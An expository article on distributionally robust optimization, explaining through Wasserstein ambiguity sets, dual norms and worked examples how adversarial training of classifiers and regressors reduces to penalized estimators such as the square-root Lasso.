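# Distributionally robust optimization as a link between adversarial training and regularized estimation

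## What adversarial training, distributional robustness and regularization are

Adversarial training, distributionally robust optimization and regularization are methods for fitting a statistical model so that it also predicts well on data outside its training set. Regularization comes from statistics and adds a penalty on large coefficients to the training loss. Distributionally robust optimization (DRO) developed in operations research and minimizes the loss under the worst probability distribution in some neighbourhood of the data. Adversarial training is a technique for neural networks that minimizes the loss after each training input has been moved a short way in the direction that increases the loss most. For several standard models these methods lead to the same minimization problem, and for others to nearly the same one. A theorem about one method then holds for another, and the penalty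 weight, which had looked arbitrary, is the distance the data may move.

### Fitting a model, with and without a penalty

The training data are $n$ samples $(x_i, y_i)$. Each input $x_i$ is a list of $d$ numbers, called features, and $y_i$ is the output the model should predict. In *Surprises in adversarially-trained linear regression*, Ribeiro, Zachariah and Schön (2022) use a typical data set of 442 diabetes patients, with ten features (age, sex, body mass index, average blood pressure and six blood serum measurements) and an output that measures how far the disease had progressed a year later. A linear model multiplies each feature by a coefficient and adds up the products, which gives the inner product $x^\top\beta$, where $\beta$ is the list of coefficients.

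A loss function $\ell(\beta; x, y)$ measures how badly the model does on one sample. Empirical risk minimization chooses the coefficients with the smallest average loss on the training data:

$$\min_\beta \; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n \ell(\beta; x_i, y_i).$$

In linear regression the output is a number and the loss is the squared error $(y - x^\top\beta)^2$. In logistic regression the output is a label, $+1$ or $-1$, and the model gives the label $y$ the probability $1/(1+e^{-y\,x^\top\beta})$. The loss is minus the logarithm of that probability, $\log(1+e^{-y\,x^\top\beta})$. It is close to zero when $x^\top\beta$ has the same sign as $y$ and $|x^\top\beta|$ is large, and it grows roughly in proportion to $|x^\top\beta|$ when the signs differ.

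With few samples and many features, the coefficients that win on the training data owe part of their success to noise. This is overfitting. Once $d$ exceeds $n$, linear regression can usually fit the training data perfectly in infinitely many ways, and the average loss gives no reason to prefer one of them. A regularized estimator adds a penalty, with a weight $\lambda$ that sets how much the size of the coefficients counts. For linear regression the classical choices are:

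- Ridge regression, which minimizes $\frac{1}{n}\sum_i (y_i - x_i^\top\beta)^2 + \lambda\|\beta\|_2^2$, where $\|\beta\|_2^2$ is the sum of the squared coefficients.
- The Lasso, which minimizes $\frac{1}{n}\sum_i (y_i - x_i^\top\beta)^2 + \lambda\|\beta\|_1$, where $\|\beta\|_1$ is the sum of the absolute coefficients.
- The square-root Lasso, which minimizes $\sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum_i (y_i - x_i^\top\beta)^2} + \lambda\|\beta\|_1$.

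Ridge regression shrinks all coefficients but seldom makes any of them exactly zero, whereas the Lasso sets some to zero and so also selects features.

The square root in the last formula looks like a detail. Belloni, Chernozhukov and Wang (2010), in *Square-Root Lasso*, introduced it to solve a practical problem with $\lambda$. Suppose that the outputs follow $y_i = x_i^\top\beta^* + \sigma\varepsilon_i$, where $\beta^*$ holds the true coefficients and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the noise. At $\beta^*$ the gradient of the mean squared error is $-\frac{2\sigma}{n}\sum_i x_i\varepsilon_i$. That is pure noise, and a good $\lambda$ should just outweigh its largest entry. The right $\lambda$ for the Lasso therefore grows with $\sigma$, which is unknown and hard to estimate when $d$ is much larger than $n$. The gradient of the root mean squared error at the same point is

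$$-\,\frac{\frac{1}{n}\sum_i x_i\varepsilon_i}{\sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum_i \varepsilon_i^2}},$$

and here $\sigma$ has cancelled. Statisticians call a method pivotal when its tuning parameter does not depend on the noise level in this way.

Each penalty weight in one version of the Lasso still has a corresponding weight in the other that gives the same minimizers, an older theorem restated in *A First Course in Sparse Optimization* (2026). Setting the gradients to zero shows that if $\hat\beta$ solves the square-root Lasso with weight $\lambda$ and does not fit the data perfectly, it also solves the Lasso with weight $2\lambda$ times the root mean squared error of $\hat\beta$. The conversion between the two weights therefore depends on the residuals, so we can't know it before fitting the model.

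### Training against an adversary

An adversarial example is an input that differs only slightly from an ordinary one but makes a model fail. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) showed how easily such examples arise, even in logistic regression. A logistic regression model distinguished handwritten threes from sevens with an error rate of 1.6%. Shifting every pixel by 0.25, on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, in the direction that increased the model's loss most raised the error rate to 99%.

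Their explanation is that small changes add up across features. If every feature moves by $\delta$ in the harmful direction, $x^\top\beta$ changes by $\delta\|\beta\|_1$, which grows with the number of features even though no single feature moves by more than $\delta$. For a neural network, the same idea gives an approximate attack, the fast gradient sign method, which moves each feature by a fixed amount according to the sign of the loss gradient. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy then trained networks on an equal mixture of the ordinary loss and the loss under this attack. The error rate on attacked digits fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. More surprisingly, one network's error rate on unaltered digits also fell, from 0.94% to 0.84%. Adversarial training had acted as a regularizer, and the three researchers noted its resemblance to a penalty on $\|\beta\|_1$.

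Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, gave adversarial training the form that most later work uses, a minimization with a maximization inside it. On a finite training set it reads

$$\min_\beta \; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n \; \max_{\|\Delta_i\|\le\delta} \; \ell(\beta;\, x_i+\Delta_i,\, y_i).$$

The inner maximization is the attack, which finds for each sample the disturbance $\Delta_i$ of size at most $\delta$ that raises the loss most. The outer minimization is the training. Mądry and colleagues trace such formulations back to the statistician Abraham Wald, whose work long predates adversarial training.

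Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a deep network. Mądry and colleagues approximated it by projected gradient descent, which takes repeated gradient steps and returns to the permitted region after each one. They restarted the search from up to 100,000 random points around an image and found that the final losses were close together. This is good evidence that gradient methods would not find a much worse disturbance, though there may be isolated ones that these methods miss. Against the strongest attacks they tried, their best networks were right on more than 89% of handwritten digits and on 46% of the small colour photographs in the CIFAR-10 data set. In a linear model, a dual norm solves the inner problem without a search.

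### Norms and dual norms

The condition $\|\Delta_i\|\le\delta$ can use different norms to measure a disturbance. The maximum norm $\|\Delta\|_\infty$ is the largest absolute entry, so bounding it by $\delta$ allows every feature to change by up to $\delta$ at once. The Euclidean norm $\|\Delta\|_2$ is ordinary length, so bounding it by $\delta$ limits the sum of the squared changes across all features to $\delta^2$.

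Every norm has a dual norm, the largest inner product of a vector with any vector of norm at most one:

$$\|\beta\|_* = \max_{\|u\|\le 1} u^\top\beta.$$

Let $\beta = (3,-4)$. For the maximum norm, we maximize $3u_1 - 4u_2$ with both entries of $u$ between $-1$ and $1$. The maximum is at $u=(1,-1)$, which gives $3+4=7$, the sum of the absolute entries of $\beta$. For the Euclidean norm, the best $u$ is the vector of length one in the direction of $\beta$, $u=(0.6,-0.8)$. It gives $1.8+3.2=5$, the ordinary length of $\beta$. In general, the dual of the maximum norm is the sum of absolute values, and the Euclidean norm is its own dual.

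The dual norm determines how far a disturbance can shift a prediction. If an input moves by at most $\delta$, then $x^\top\beta$ changes by at most $\delta\|\beta\|_*$, and some permitted move attains this bound. With $\beta=(3,-4)$ and $\delta=0.1$, the prediction can shift by 0.7 if the move is measured in the maximum norm and by 0.5 if it is measured in the Euclidean norm. The penalties in the following sections all start from this quantity.

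### The worst distribution near the data

The empirical distribution $\hat P_n$ puts probability $1/n$ on each training sample. The average training loss is the expected loss under $\hat P_n$, so empirical risk minimization treats the sample as if it were the whole population. DRO surrounds $\hat P_n$ with an ambiguity set, a set $\mathcal{B}$ of distributions that might describe future data, and solves

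$$\min_\beta \; \sup_{Q\in\mathcal{B}} \; \mathbb{E}_Q\big[\ell(\beta; x, y)\big].$$

The inner part, the worst expected loss of a given $\beta$ over the ambiguity set, is the robust loss.

What remains is to say which distributions are near the data. The Wasserstein distance treats a distribution as a pile of earth and asks how much work it takes to reshape it into another. Picture three unit masses on a line, at 0, 2 and 5. One way to disturb them is to push every mass one step to the right, to 1, 3 and 6. Another is to leave the first two alone and push the third from 5 to 8. The total movement is three steps in both cases. Whether the two disturbances count as equally large depends on the transport order $p$, because the distance averages the $p$-th powers of the moves and then takes the $p$-th root:

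| Disturbance | $p=1$ | $p=2$ | $p=\infty$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each mass moves by 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| One mass moves by 3 | 1 | 1.73 | 3 |

At $p=\infty$ only the largest move counts. The general definition has to allow for masses that split on the way. A coupling $\pi$ is a joint distribution of start and end points whose two marginals are the given distributions, in other words a complete plan for the move. The $p$-Wasserstein distance is the cost of the cheapest plan:

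$$W_p(Q,\hat P_n) = \Big(\inf_{\pi} \; \mathbb{E}_{(z,z')\sim\pi}\,\|z-z'\|^p\Big)^{1/p}.$$

The ambiguity set of radius $\delta$ contains every distribution $Q$, discrete or continuous, with $W_p(Q,\hat P_n)\le\delta$. Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann (2024), in their survey *Distributionally Robust Optimization*, prove that $W_p$ never decreases as $p$ grows and that $W_\infty$ is its limit. At a fixed radius, a higher order $p$ therefore gives a smaller ambiguity set. The order also determines how unevenly an adversary can move the samples. If all other samples stay fixed, the adversary can move one sample's entire mass a distance of up to $n^{1/p}\delta$. With 442 patients, that is $442\,\delta$ for $p=1$, about $21\,\delta$ for $p=2$, and $\delta$ for $p=\infty$. When $p=\infty$, each sample can move up to $\delta$ regardless of how far the others move, as in adversarial training, and under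 mild conditions the distributionally robust problem coincides with adversarial training.

A sample consists of an input and an output, and the distance between samples must assign a weight to changes in each. Most of the exact results below give changes in output infinite weight, so that only inputs move. Shafieezadeh-Abadeh, Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn (2015), in *Distributionally Robust Logistic Regression*, point out that this assumes labels are free of measurement error. They consider that assumption untenable in most applications and prefer a finite weight. The familiar penalized estimators appear in the limit as the weight goes to infinity.

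The oldest ambiguity sets contain all distributions with a given mean and variance. The economist Herbert Scarf used such a set in 1958 to decide how much stock to order when demand is uncertain. Because very different distributions can share a mean and variance, these sets do not shrink to a single distribution however much data arrives. Sets based on likelihood ratios do shrink, but when they are centred at $\hat P_n$, the adversary can only reweight the existing samples. Wasserstein sets allow the adversary to move the samples, which is why they connect to adversarial training.

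DRO and classical robust statistics have different purposes. *Distributionally Robust Optimization and Robust Statistics* (Blanchet, Li and colleagues, 2024) explains the difference by timing. DRO guards against a change in the data distribution after the fit, so it minimizes the maximum expected loss over a set of possible distributions. Robust statistics corrects for outliers that contaminated the data before the fit, so it minimizes the loss over both the parameter and the possible clean distributions. A DRO estimator offers no general protection against outliers in its training data.

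### How the connection came to light

Shafieezadeh-Abadeh, Kuhn and Mohajerin Esfahani (2017), in *Regularization via Mass Transportation*, credit Laurent El Ghaoui and Hervé Lebret with the first link between robustness and regularization. El Ghaoui and Lebret showed in the late 1990s that least squares under a bounded disturbance of the whole data matrix amounts to a penalty on the Euclidean norm of $\beta$. Xu, Caramanis and Mannor (2008), in *Robust Regression and Lasso*, bounded the disturbance of each feature separately. If the data matrix $X$ has one row per sample and one column per feature, and each column can move by a vector of Euclidean length at most $c$, then the worst case of the residual norm $\|y-X\beta\|_2$ is exactly $\|y-X\beta\|_2 + c\|\beta\|_1$. This is the square-root Lasso with $\lambda = c/\sqrt{n}$. Ribeiro, Zachariah and Schön later compared this case with adversarial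 training, which differs only in bounding the disturbance of each row instead of each column.

Between 2015 and 2019, several papers considered disturbed probability distributions instead of disturbed matrices. Shafieezadeh-Abadeh, Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn obtained penalized logistic regression from a Wasserstein ambiguity set of order 1. Blanchet, Kang and Murthy (2016), in *Robust Wasserstein Profile Inference and Applications to Machine Learning*, found exact representations of the square-root Lasso, penalized logistic regression and the support vector machine, a classifier that penalizes samples too close to the boundary between the classes or on the wrong side of it. They argue that the change from matrices to distributions is substantive. Probability theory describes how far $\hat P_n$ strays from the true distribution as $n$ grows, which gives a rule for choosing $\delta$ that the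 earlier robust regression lacked. *Regularization via Mass Transportation* extended the approach to many more loss functions, to kernel methods and, approximately, to neural networks.

A separate line of work, on linear adversarial training, also led to a link with regularized regression. Several groups first wrote the worst-case squared loss in closed form, mainly to study how well adversarially trained models generalize. From 2022, Ribeiro, Zachariah and Schön studied the solutions themselves and compared them with the Lasso and ridge regression. Together with Bach, they proved in *Regularization properties of adversarially-trained linear regression* (2023) that adversarial training under the maximum norm shares the pivotal property of the square-root Lasso. Stefansson, Vävinggren and Ribeiro (2026) joined the two lines of work in *Distributionally robust linear regression through the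 lens of adversarial training*. Their family of estimators, with $p$ running from 2 to infinity, has the square-root Lasso at one end and adversarially trained linear regression at the other.

### Notation

The formulas in all later sections use these symbols:

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| $n$, $d$ | number of samples, number of features |
| $\beta$ | coefficients |
| $\lambda$ | weight of a penalty |
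| $\delta$ | radius of the ambiguity set or of the permitted disturbance, always a distance |
| $p$ | transport order of the Wasserstein distance |
| $q$ | conjugate of $p$, with $1/p+1/q=1$ |
| $\lVert\cdot\rVert$, $\lVert\cdot\rVert_*$ | norm that measures disturbances of the input, and its dual |

The conjugate of 2 is 2, and 1 and infinity are conjugate to each other. The order $p$ is independent of the norm. It determines how a budget spreads over samples, while the norm determines how the budget spreads over the features of one sample.

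The original papers use some symbols differently, so their formulas can't always be compared directly. Ribeiro, Bach and colleagues use $p$ for the number of features, while Blanchet, Kang and Murthy use it to label the norm in the penalty and use $\rho$ for the transport order. The symbol $\delta$ is the easiest to misread because Blanchet and colleagues use it in two ways in the same paper. For linear regression, $\delta$ bounds the average *squared* distance, so the penalty has weight $\sqrt{\delta}$, and $\delta=0.01$ is a radius of 0.1 in the notation above. In their theorem on logistic regression and support vector machines, $\delta$ refers to a distance that is not squared.

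## Writing adversarial training as a distributionally robust problem

At transport order infinity, adversarial training and DRO give the same loss for every choice of coefficients. The proof has two short steps and shows what changes when the adversary has an average budget instead of a limit on each input.

### From single inputs to distributions

Fix the coefficients $\beta$ and let only the inputs move. The claim is that

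$$\sup_{W_\infty(Q,\hat P_n)\le\delta}\mathbb{E}_Q\big[\ell(\beta;x,y)\big] \;=\; \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\,\sup_{\|\Delta_i\|\le\delta}\ell(\beta;x_i+\Delta_i,y_i).$$

The left side is at least as large as the right. For any disturbances $\Delta_i$ of size at most $\delta$, the distribution that puts probability $1/n$ on each disturbed sample $(x_i+\Delta_i,y_i)$ lies in the ball, because no mass has moved further than $\delta$. Its expected loss is the average of the disturbed losses. Maximizing this average over the disturbances gives the right side.

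The left side is also no larger. For any $Q$ in the ball, some coupling of $\hat P_n$ and $Q$ moves no mass further than $\delta$. The mass that starts at sample $i$ may spread over many end points. Let $Q_i$ be the distribution of those end points. Then $Q$ is the average of $Q_1,\dots,Q_n$, and the expected loss under $Q$ is the average of the expected losses under the $Q_i$. Every end point of $Q_i$ lies within $\delta$ of $x_i$, so the expected loss under $Q_i$ is at most the largest loss within $\delta$ of $x_i$.

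The adversary therefore gains nothing by spreading out a sample's mass, because the average loss cannot exceed the maximum loss. The equality holds for every $\beta$, so both problems have the same minimizers.

Zhang, Yang and Gao (2022), in *A Simple and General Duality Proof for Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization*, prove the equality for any starting distribution, not only a finite sample. The data must lie in a complete and separable metric space, such as Euclidean space, and the cost of a move must be finite and continuous. The loss only has to be measurable and have an expected value above minus infinity under the starting distribution. It need not be convex, so the equality holds for a neural network as well as for a linear model. The theorem as stated does not cover an infinite cost for moving labels, but the two steps above still work for a finite training set.

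The second step can fail because the Wasserstein distance is an infimum, and in some unusual spaces no coupling attains it. Zhang and colleagues give an example in which the starting distribution is uniform on the left edge of a unit square and the loss is 1 on the right edge and 0 elsewhere. They define the distance from a point on the left edge to the right edge as 102 straight across, but $101+s$ if the point also shifts up or down by some $s>0$. No point can reach the right edge by moving a distance of 101. But if neighbouring short stretches of the edge swap places as they cross, every point can move a distance as close to 101 as one likes, so the distance between the uniform distributions on the two edges is exactly 101. At that radius the distributionally robust problem has the value 1 and the pointwise problem has the value 0. All distinct points in this space are at least 100 apart,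 so it is not separable. The gap also arises only when the ball includes its boundary. If the distributions must be strictly closer than $\delta$ and the moves strictly shorter than $\delta$, a mild measurability condition is enough to make the two problems equal.

### An average budget

At a finite order $p$, the ball limits the average of the $p$-th powers of the moves. If each sample moves as a whole, the constraint is

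$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\|\Delta_i\|^p\le\delta^p.$$

The adversary can now move samples less where moving them gains little and move the others farther. It may also gain by splitting a sample's mass between two places. Gao and Kleywegt (2016), in *Distributionally Robust Stochastic Optimization with Wasserstein Distance*, prove that whenever a worst distribution exists, there is one that splits at most one sample in this way and moves all the others whole.

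They illustrate this with the probability of a set, which for a classifier amounts to counting errors. A correctly classified sample is worth moving only if it gets to the decision boundary. The adversary therefore starts with the samples closest to the boundary and works outwards until the budget runs out, moving only part of the last one. Suppose that a classifier gets four samples right, at distances 0.1, 0.2, 0.6 and 1 from the boundary, that a sample on the boundary counts as an error, and that $\delta=0.1$:

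| Order | What reaches the boundary | Worst-case error rate |
|---|---|---|
| $p=1$ | the first two samples and a sixth of the third | 54% |
| $p=2$ | the first sample and three quarters of the second | 44% |
| $p=\infty$ | the first sample | 25% |

When the loss has no upper limit, a low order also lets the adversary move a small fraction of the mass very far. Gao and Kleywegt consider a single data point at 0 and a loss that stays at zero up to some threshold and then rises with slope 1. With the threshold at 1 and $\delta=0.5$, adversarial training gives zero loss because the point can't move past 0.5. At order 1, the adversary can send a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the mass to $0.5/\varepsilon$, which uses the whole budget and gives an expected loss of $0.5-\varepsilon$. This approaches 0.5 as $\varepsilon$ shrinks, so the robust loss is 0.5, although no distribution attains it. An attacker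 who can alter every image only slightly can't make such moves, so order 1 is a better description of future data in which a few records lie very far from anything in the training set.

### The price of moving mass

A direct search through a Wasserstein ball is hopeless in general. Even checking whether a given distribution belongs to the ball is #P-hard, which means at least as hard as counting the solutions of an NP problem, as Shafiee, Aolaritei and colleagues (2023) note in *New Perspectives on Regularization and Computation in Optimal Transport-Based Distributionally Robust Optimization*. Strong duality avoids the search. Writing $z$ for a sample $(x,y)$, it states that for finite $p$ and $\delta>0$

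$$\sup_{W_p(Q,\hat P_n)\le\delta}\mathbb{E}_Q[\ell(\beta;z)] \;=\; \min_{\lambda\ge0}\Big\{\lambda\delta^p+\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\sup_z\big[\ell(\beta;z)-\lambda\|z-z_i\|^p\big]\Big\}.$$

The right-hand side has $n$ separate searches, one around each sample, connected by a single number $\lambda$. In this section, $\lambda$ weights a penalty on transport, not on the coefficients.

The multiplier $\lambda$ replaces the adversary's budget with a penalty of $\lambda$ for each unit of $\|z-z_i\|^p$, so the adversary moves a sample only if the loss rises by more than the penalty. If $\lambda$ is too small, the adversary moves too much, and if it is too large, part of the budget goes unused. At the minimizing $\lambda$, the adversary can use exactly the budget or gains nothing from using the rest. In the table's case $p=2$, with $\lambda=25$, moving the first sample raises its loss by 1 and incurs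 a penalty of $25\times0.1^2=0.25$, for a net gain of 0.75. The penalty for the second is $25\times0.2^2=1$, which equals the gain, so the adversary is indifferent and can move any part of it. For the other two, the penalty exceeds the gain. The formula gives $25\times0.01+0.75/4=0.4375$, the 44% in the table.

Zhang and colleagues' proof relies mainly on the concavity of one function. Let $L(b)$ be the largest expected loss when the average transport cost is at most $b=\delta^p$. Mixing two distributions averages their expected losses, and the mixture's transport cost is at most the same weighted average of their costs, so $L$ is concave. It is therefore the lower envelope of its tangents. The tangent with slope $\lambda$ has the intercept $\max_b\{L(b)-\lambda b\}$, which is the largest expected loss after subtracting $\lambda$ times the average transport cost. Since the samples no longer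 share a transport budget, each can be maximized separately, and the intercept is an average of $n$ maxima. Adding $\lambda b$ to the intercept gives the tangent's height at the given budget $b$, and minimizing this height over $\lambda$ gives $L(b)$.

This last separation requires exchanging the expectation and the supremum. Zhang and colleagues show that the formula holds if and only if this exchange is valid, which it always is for a finite training set. Gao and Kleywegt had reached a similar result for losses that are upper semicontinuous in the data, by constructing nearly worst-case distributions. The formula can fail at $\delta=0$. For example, suppose the only sample lies at 0, and the loss is 0 there and 1 everywhere else. The robust loss is then 1 for every positive radius, but 0 without an adversary.

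There is no such multiplier at $p=\infty$. A mixture of two distributions is then within the larger of their two distances from the data, so the robust loss need not be concave and can jump. In the example with four samples, the worst-case error rate at $p=\infty$ is zero until $\delta$ reaches 0.1, where it jumps to 25%.

Worst-case distributions also provide adversarial examples. Shafiee and colleagues first computed the worst-case distribution for a fixed image classifier, and the resulting images could deceive only an algorithm. They then computed an equilibrium, in which the distribution is worst for the classifier and the classifier is best for that distribution. The images from the equilibrium could also deceive people.

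### Fixing the price

For a neural network, even the search around a single sample is hard. Sinha, Namkoong and Duchi (2017), in *Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training*, therefore give up choosing $\delta$ and fix $\lambda$ in advance. With a cost $c$ for moving an input, they solve

$$\min_\beta\;\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\sup_x\big[\ell(\beta;x,y_i)-\lambda\,c(x,x_i)\big].$$

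This form makes the inner problem easy to solve when the loss is smooth and the penalty weight is large enough. Suppose that the gradient of the loss with respect to the input changes by at most $L$ times the distance the input moves, and that $c$ is the squared Euclidean distance. The loss may still curve upwards, but multiplying $c$ by a penalty weight above $L$ gives a term that curves upwards more strongly. The loss minus this term is strongly concave, so it has a single peak, which gradient ascent finds quickly. Training alternates between gradient ascent from a training input to its disturbed version and a gradient step on $\beta$ at the disturbed input. It took 5 to 10 times as long as ordinary training, about the same as other forms of adversarial training.

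The guarantee requires a smooth network and a large penalty $\lambda$, which limits it to small disturbances. Sinha and colleagues therefore recommend smooth activation functions over the common rectified linear unit, whose kink makes the worst disturbance NP-hard to find. With $\lambda$ fixed, the radius is a result of training, determined by the average transport cost at the solution. Still, any fixed $\lambda$ gives an upper bound on the robust loss at every radius, because the duality formula takes the minimum over all values of $\lambda$. Sinha and colleagues use this bound as a certificate, and it is tight at the radius that training achieved. Their symbol $\rho$ bounds the average transport cost, so for squared distances it corresponds to $\delta^2$.

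They describe the objective of Mądry and colleagues as a constrained version of their own penalized objective. The two are similar, but adversarial training limits how far each sample moves, while the penalized form is a relaxation of DRO at order 2, where samples share a budget. Suppose that the loss rises around a sample with a constant slope $g$. In adversarial training, the input moves by $\delta$ whatever the slope, and the loss rises by $g\delta$. With a penalty of $\lambda$ times the squared distance, the input moves by $g/(2\lambda)$, and the rise in loss minus the penalty is $g^2/(4\lambda)$. Inputs at which the loss is steep therefore move further under the penalty, so the penalized form protects less evenly than adversarial training does.

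### Choosing the transport cost

The loss sets a lower limit on the order. Linear regression with the squared loss shows what happens below it. Let the adversary move a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the mass by $\delta\varepsilon^{-1/p}$ in the direction that changes the prediction most. The average $p$-th power of the moves is $\varepsilon\cdot\delta^p/\varepsilon=\delta^p$, exactly the budget. The residuals of the moved mass grow by $\delta\varepsilon^{-1/p}\|\beta\|_*$, so the expected squared loss is at least

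$$\varepsilon\,\big(\delta\varepsilon^{-1/p}\|\beta\|_*\big)^2=\delta^2\|\beta\|_*^2\;\varepsilon^{1-2/p}.$$

For $p<2$ the exponent is negative, and the loss goes to infinity as $\varepsilon$ shrinks. With $p=1$, $\delta=0.1$ and $\|\beta\|_*=1$, moving one ten-thousandth of the mass by 1,000 produces a loss of 100, and moving a millionth by 100,000 produces a loss of 10,000. At every positive radius, the robust loss is infinite for every $\beta$ except zero, so the method returns the zero vector whatever the data. Stefansson and colleagues restrict their family of estimators to $p\ge2$ for this reason. At $p=2$ the exponent is zero because the loss and the transport cost grow at the same rate with distance, which leads to the square-root Lasso.

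Gao and Kleywegt state the general rule that if the loss grows faster than the $p$-th power of distance, the robust loss is infinite at every positive radius. The logistic loss grows only linearly, so $p=1$ is enough to keep its robust loss finite. No finite $p$ is enough for a loss that grows exponentially. Zhang and colleagues show this for the entropic risk measure, a measure from finance based on the average exponential of a portfolio's loss. Its worst case is infinite for every finite $p$ and finite for $p=\infty$. The rule concerns unbounded data. If inputs must stay in a bounded set, as with pixels whose brightness lies between 0 and 1, a continuous loss stays bounded too.

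The norm on the inputs can be chosen separately, and its dual appears in the penalty. A cost function can also rule out certain moves by assigning them an infinite value. Sinha and colleagues point out that this can confine an attack to a small region of an image. Shafiee and colleagues describe a softer version, in which assigning a high but finite value to moves into a region keeps that region's probability low under every distribution in the ball.

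The same device decides whether labels may move. The residual of a linear model is an inner product in which the output has the coefficient 1:

$$y-x^\top\beta=(-\beta,1)^\top(x,y).$$

If only $x$ can move, a move of size $t$ changes the residual by at most $t\|\beta\|_*$. If the norm covers $x$ and $y$ together, the bound is $t\|(-\beta,1)\|_*$. Blanchet and colleagues prove for order 2 that the penalty follows the same pattern, applying to $\beta$ when moving outputs has infinite cost and to $(-\beta,1)$ when the cost is finite and given by the joint norm.

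How much this matters depends on the norm. With the maximum norm, the penalty rises by 1 for every $\beta$, for example from 7 to 8 for $\beta=(3,-4)$. At order 2, adding a constant to the penalty does not change the minimizer. With the Euclidean norm, the penalty rises from $\|\beta\|_2$ to $\sqrt{\|\beta\|_2^2+1}$, which for the same $\beta$ is from 5 to about 5.1. This new penalty is almost flat near $\beta=0$, so it shrinks small coefficients much less, and the fitted model changes. For attacks on a classifier, the infinite cost is the natural choice, because an attacker who alters a picture of a three does not change its correct label.

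### Reweighting the data instead of moving them

Not every ambiguity set allows inputs to move. A divergence compares two distributions through the ratio of their probabilities at each point. Duchi and Namkoong (2016), in *Variance-based regularization with convex objectives*, use the chi-square divergence. Its ball around $\hat P_n$ consists of all ways to replace the equal weights $1/n$ by non-negative weights $w_i$ with sum 1 and

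$$\frac12\sum_{i=1}^n(nw_i-1)^2\le\rho,$$

where $\rho$ is a budget for reweighting and not a distance.

The worst case follows from one inequality. Write $\ell_i$ for the loss on sample $i$, $\bar\ell$ for the mean loss and $s^2$ for the variance of the losses across the sample. The changes in weight $u_i=w_i-1/n$ sum to zero, so

$$\sum_i w_i\ell_i=\bar\ell+\sum_i u_i(\ell_i-\bar\ell)\;\le\;\bar\ell+\sqrt{\frac{2\rho s^2}{n}}.$$

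The last step applies the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality and uses the budget to bound the $u_i$. Equality holds if the $u_i$ are proportional to $\ell_i-\bar\ell$ and use the whole budget. For losses of 1, 2, 3 and 6 with $\rho=1/2$, the worst weights are about 0.12, 0.18, 0.25 and 0.45, and they raise the expected loss from 3 to 3.94.

The formula is exact as long as none of these weights becomes negative, which means no loss can lie too far below the mean. Otherwise it overstates the worst case, by at most $2M\rho/n$ if the losses lie in an interval of length $M$. In their review of DRO, Blanchet and colleagues also credit papers by Henry Lam from 2016 and 2018 with linking divergence balls to variance penalties. Duchi and Namkoong wanted the practical benefit of convexity. When the loss is convex in $\beta$, its worst case over a set of weights is also convex, but a penalty on its standard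 deviation generally isn't. In their classification experiments, the method did better on rare classes and slightly worse on common ones.

A divergence ball does not defend against altered inputs, because it only reweights the training samples. If a network fits every sample with zero loss, its worst-case loss over the ball is also zero, even if changing each image by one brightness level would make every prediction wrong. A Wasserstein ball tests how the loss changes around each sample, whereas a variance penalty measures only how unequal the losses are across samples.

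Some divergences allow mass to appear at new points, but they still don't account for the distance between points. Gao and Kleywegt illustrate the problem with the grey levels of a photograph. They compare an observed version that has lost some contrast with the true image and with one too dark to make out. The Kullback–Leibler divergence from the observed version is 5.05 for the true image and 2.33 for the dark one, so any ball around the observed version that includes the true image also includes the dark one. The 1-Wasserstein distance is 30.7 for the true image and 84.0 for the dark one, so the true image is closer, as it should be.

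### Shifts after the fit and contamination before it

Distributionally robust optimization (DRO) can be confused with robust statistics because of its name. According to Kuhn and colleagues, the statistician Peter Huber coined "distributional robustness" in 1981 for methods that cope with outliers in the data. DRO instead guards against shifts in the distribution after the model is fitted, so it minimizes the loss under the worst distribution in a set, whereas robust statistics minimizes it under the best.

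The two can have opposite effects on the same data. Suppose we summarize the four measurements 1, 2, 3 and 30 by one number $\theta$ under the squared loss, and the set of possible distributions contains every version of the data with one measurement deleted.

| Method | Measurement deleted | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum over $\theta$ and the deletion | 30 | 2 |
| No deletion | none | 9 |
| Minimum over $\theta$ of the worst deletion | 3 | 11 |

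The optimistic method discards the outlier, while the pessimistic method keeps it and discards a measurement that fits well, because future data might contain more values like 30. If 30 is a recording error, the pessimistic choice makes the estimate worse. Kuhn and colleagues note that many estimators from robust statistics are optimistic counterparts of DRO. Using a Wasserstein ball would not remove the outlier either. At order 2, the robust loss of $\theta$ is $(\mathrm{RMSE}(\theta) + \delta)^2$, where RMSE is the root mean squared error, and its minimizer is the ordinary mean, 9, at every radius $\delta$.

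## The penalties that result in linear regression

As before, only the inputs can move. With the squared loss, the worst case over a Wasserstein ball then depends only on the residuals $r_i=y_i-x_i^\top\beta$ and the dual norm of the coefficients $\beta$.

### Order infinity and order 2

In adversarial training, a disturbance $\Delta_i$ changes the residual from $r_i$ to $r_i-\Delta_i^\top\beta$. The change lies between $-\delta\|\beta\|_*$ and $\delta\|\beta\|_*$, and it does most harm when it has full size and the same sign as $r_i$. The adversary therefore pushes every prediction the same distance away from its output, and the loss becomes

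$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\max_{\|\Delta_i\|\le\delta}\big(y_i-(x_i+\Delta_i)^\top\beta\big)^2=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\big(|r_i|+\delta\|\beta\|_*\big)^2.$$

At order 2, sample $i$ moves a distance $t_i$ of the adversary's choosing, and the mean of the $t_i^2$ can be at most $\delta^2$. The move raises $|r_i|$ by at most $t_i\|\beta\|_*$. The root mean square of a sum never exceeds the sum of the root mean squares, so the root of the worst-case loss is at most the root mean squared error (RMSE) plus $\delta\|\beta\|_*$. This also holds if a sample's mass splits on the way. The adversary reaches the bound by moving each sample in proportion to its residual, $t_i=\delta|r_i|/\mathrm{RMSE}$, which gives

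$$\sup_{W_2(Q,\hat P_n)\le\delta}\mathbb{E}_Q\big[(y-x^\top\beta)^2\big]=\big(\mathrm{RMSE}(\beta)+\delta\|\beta\|_*\big)^2.$$

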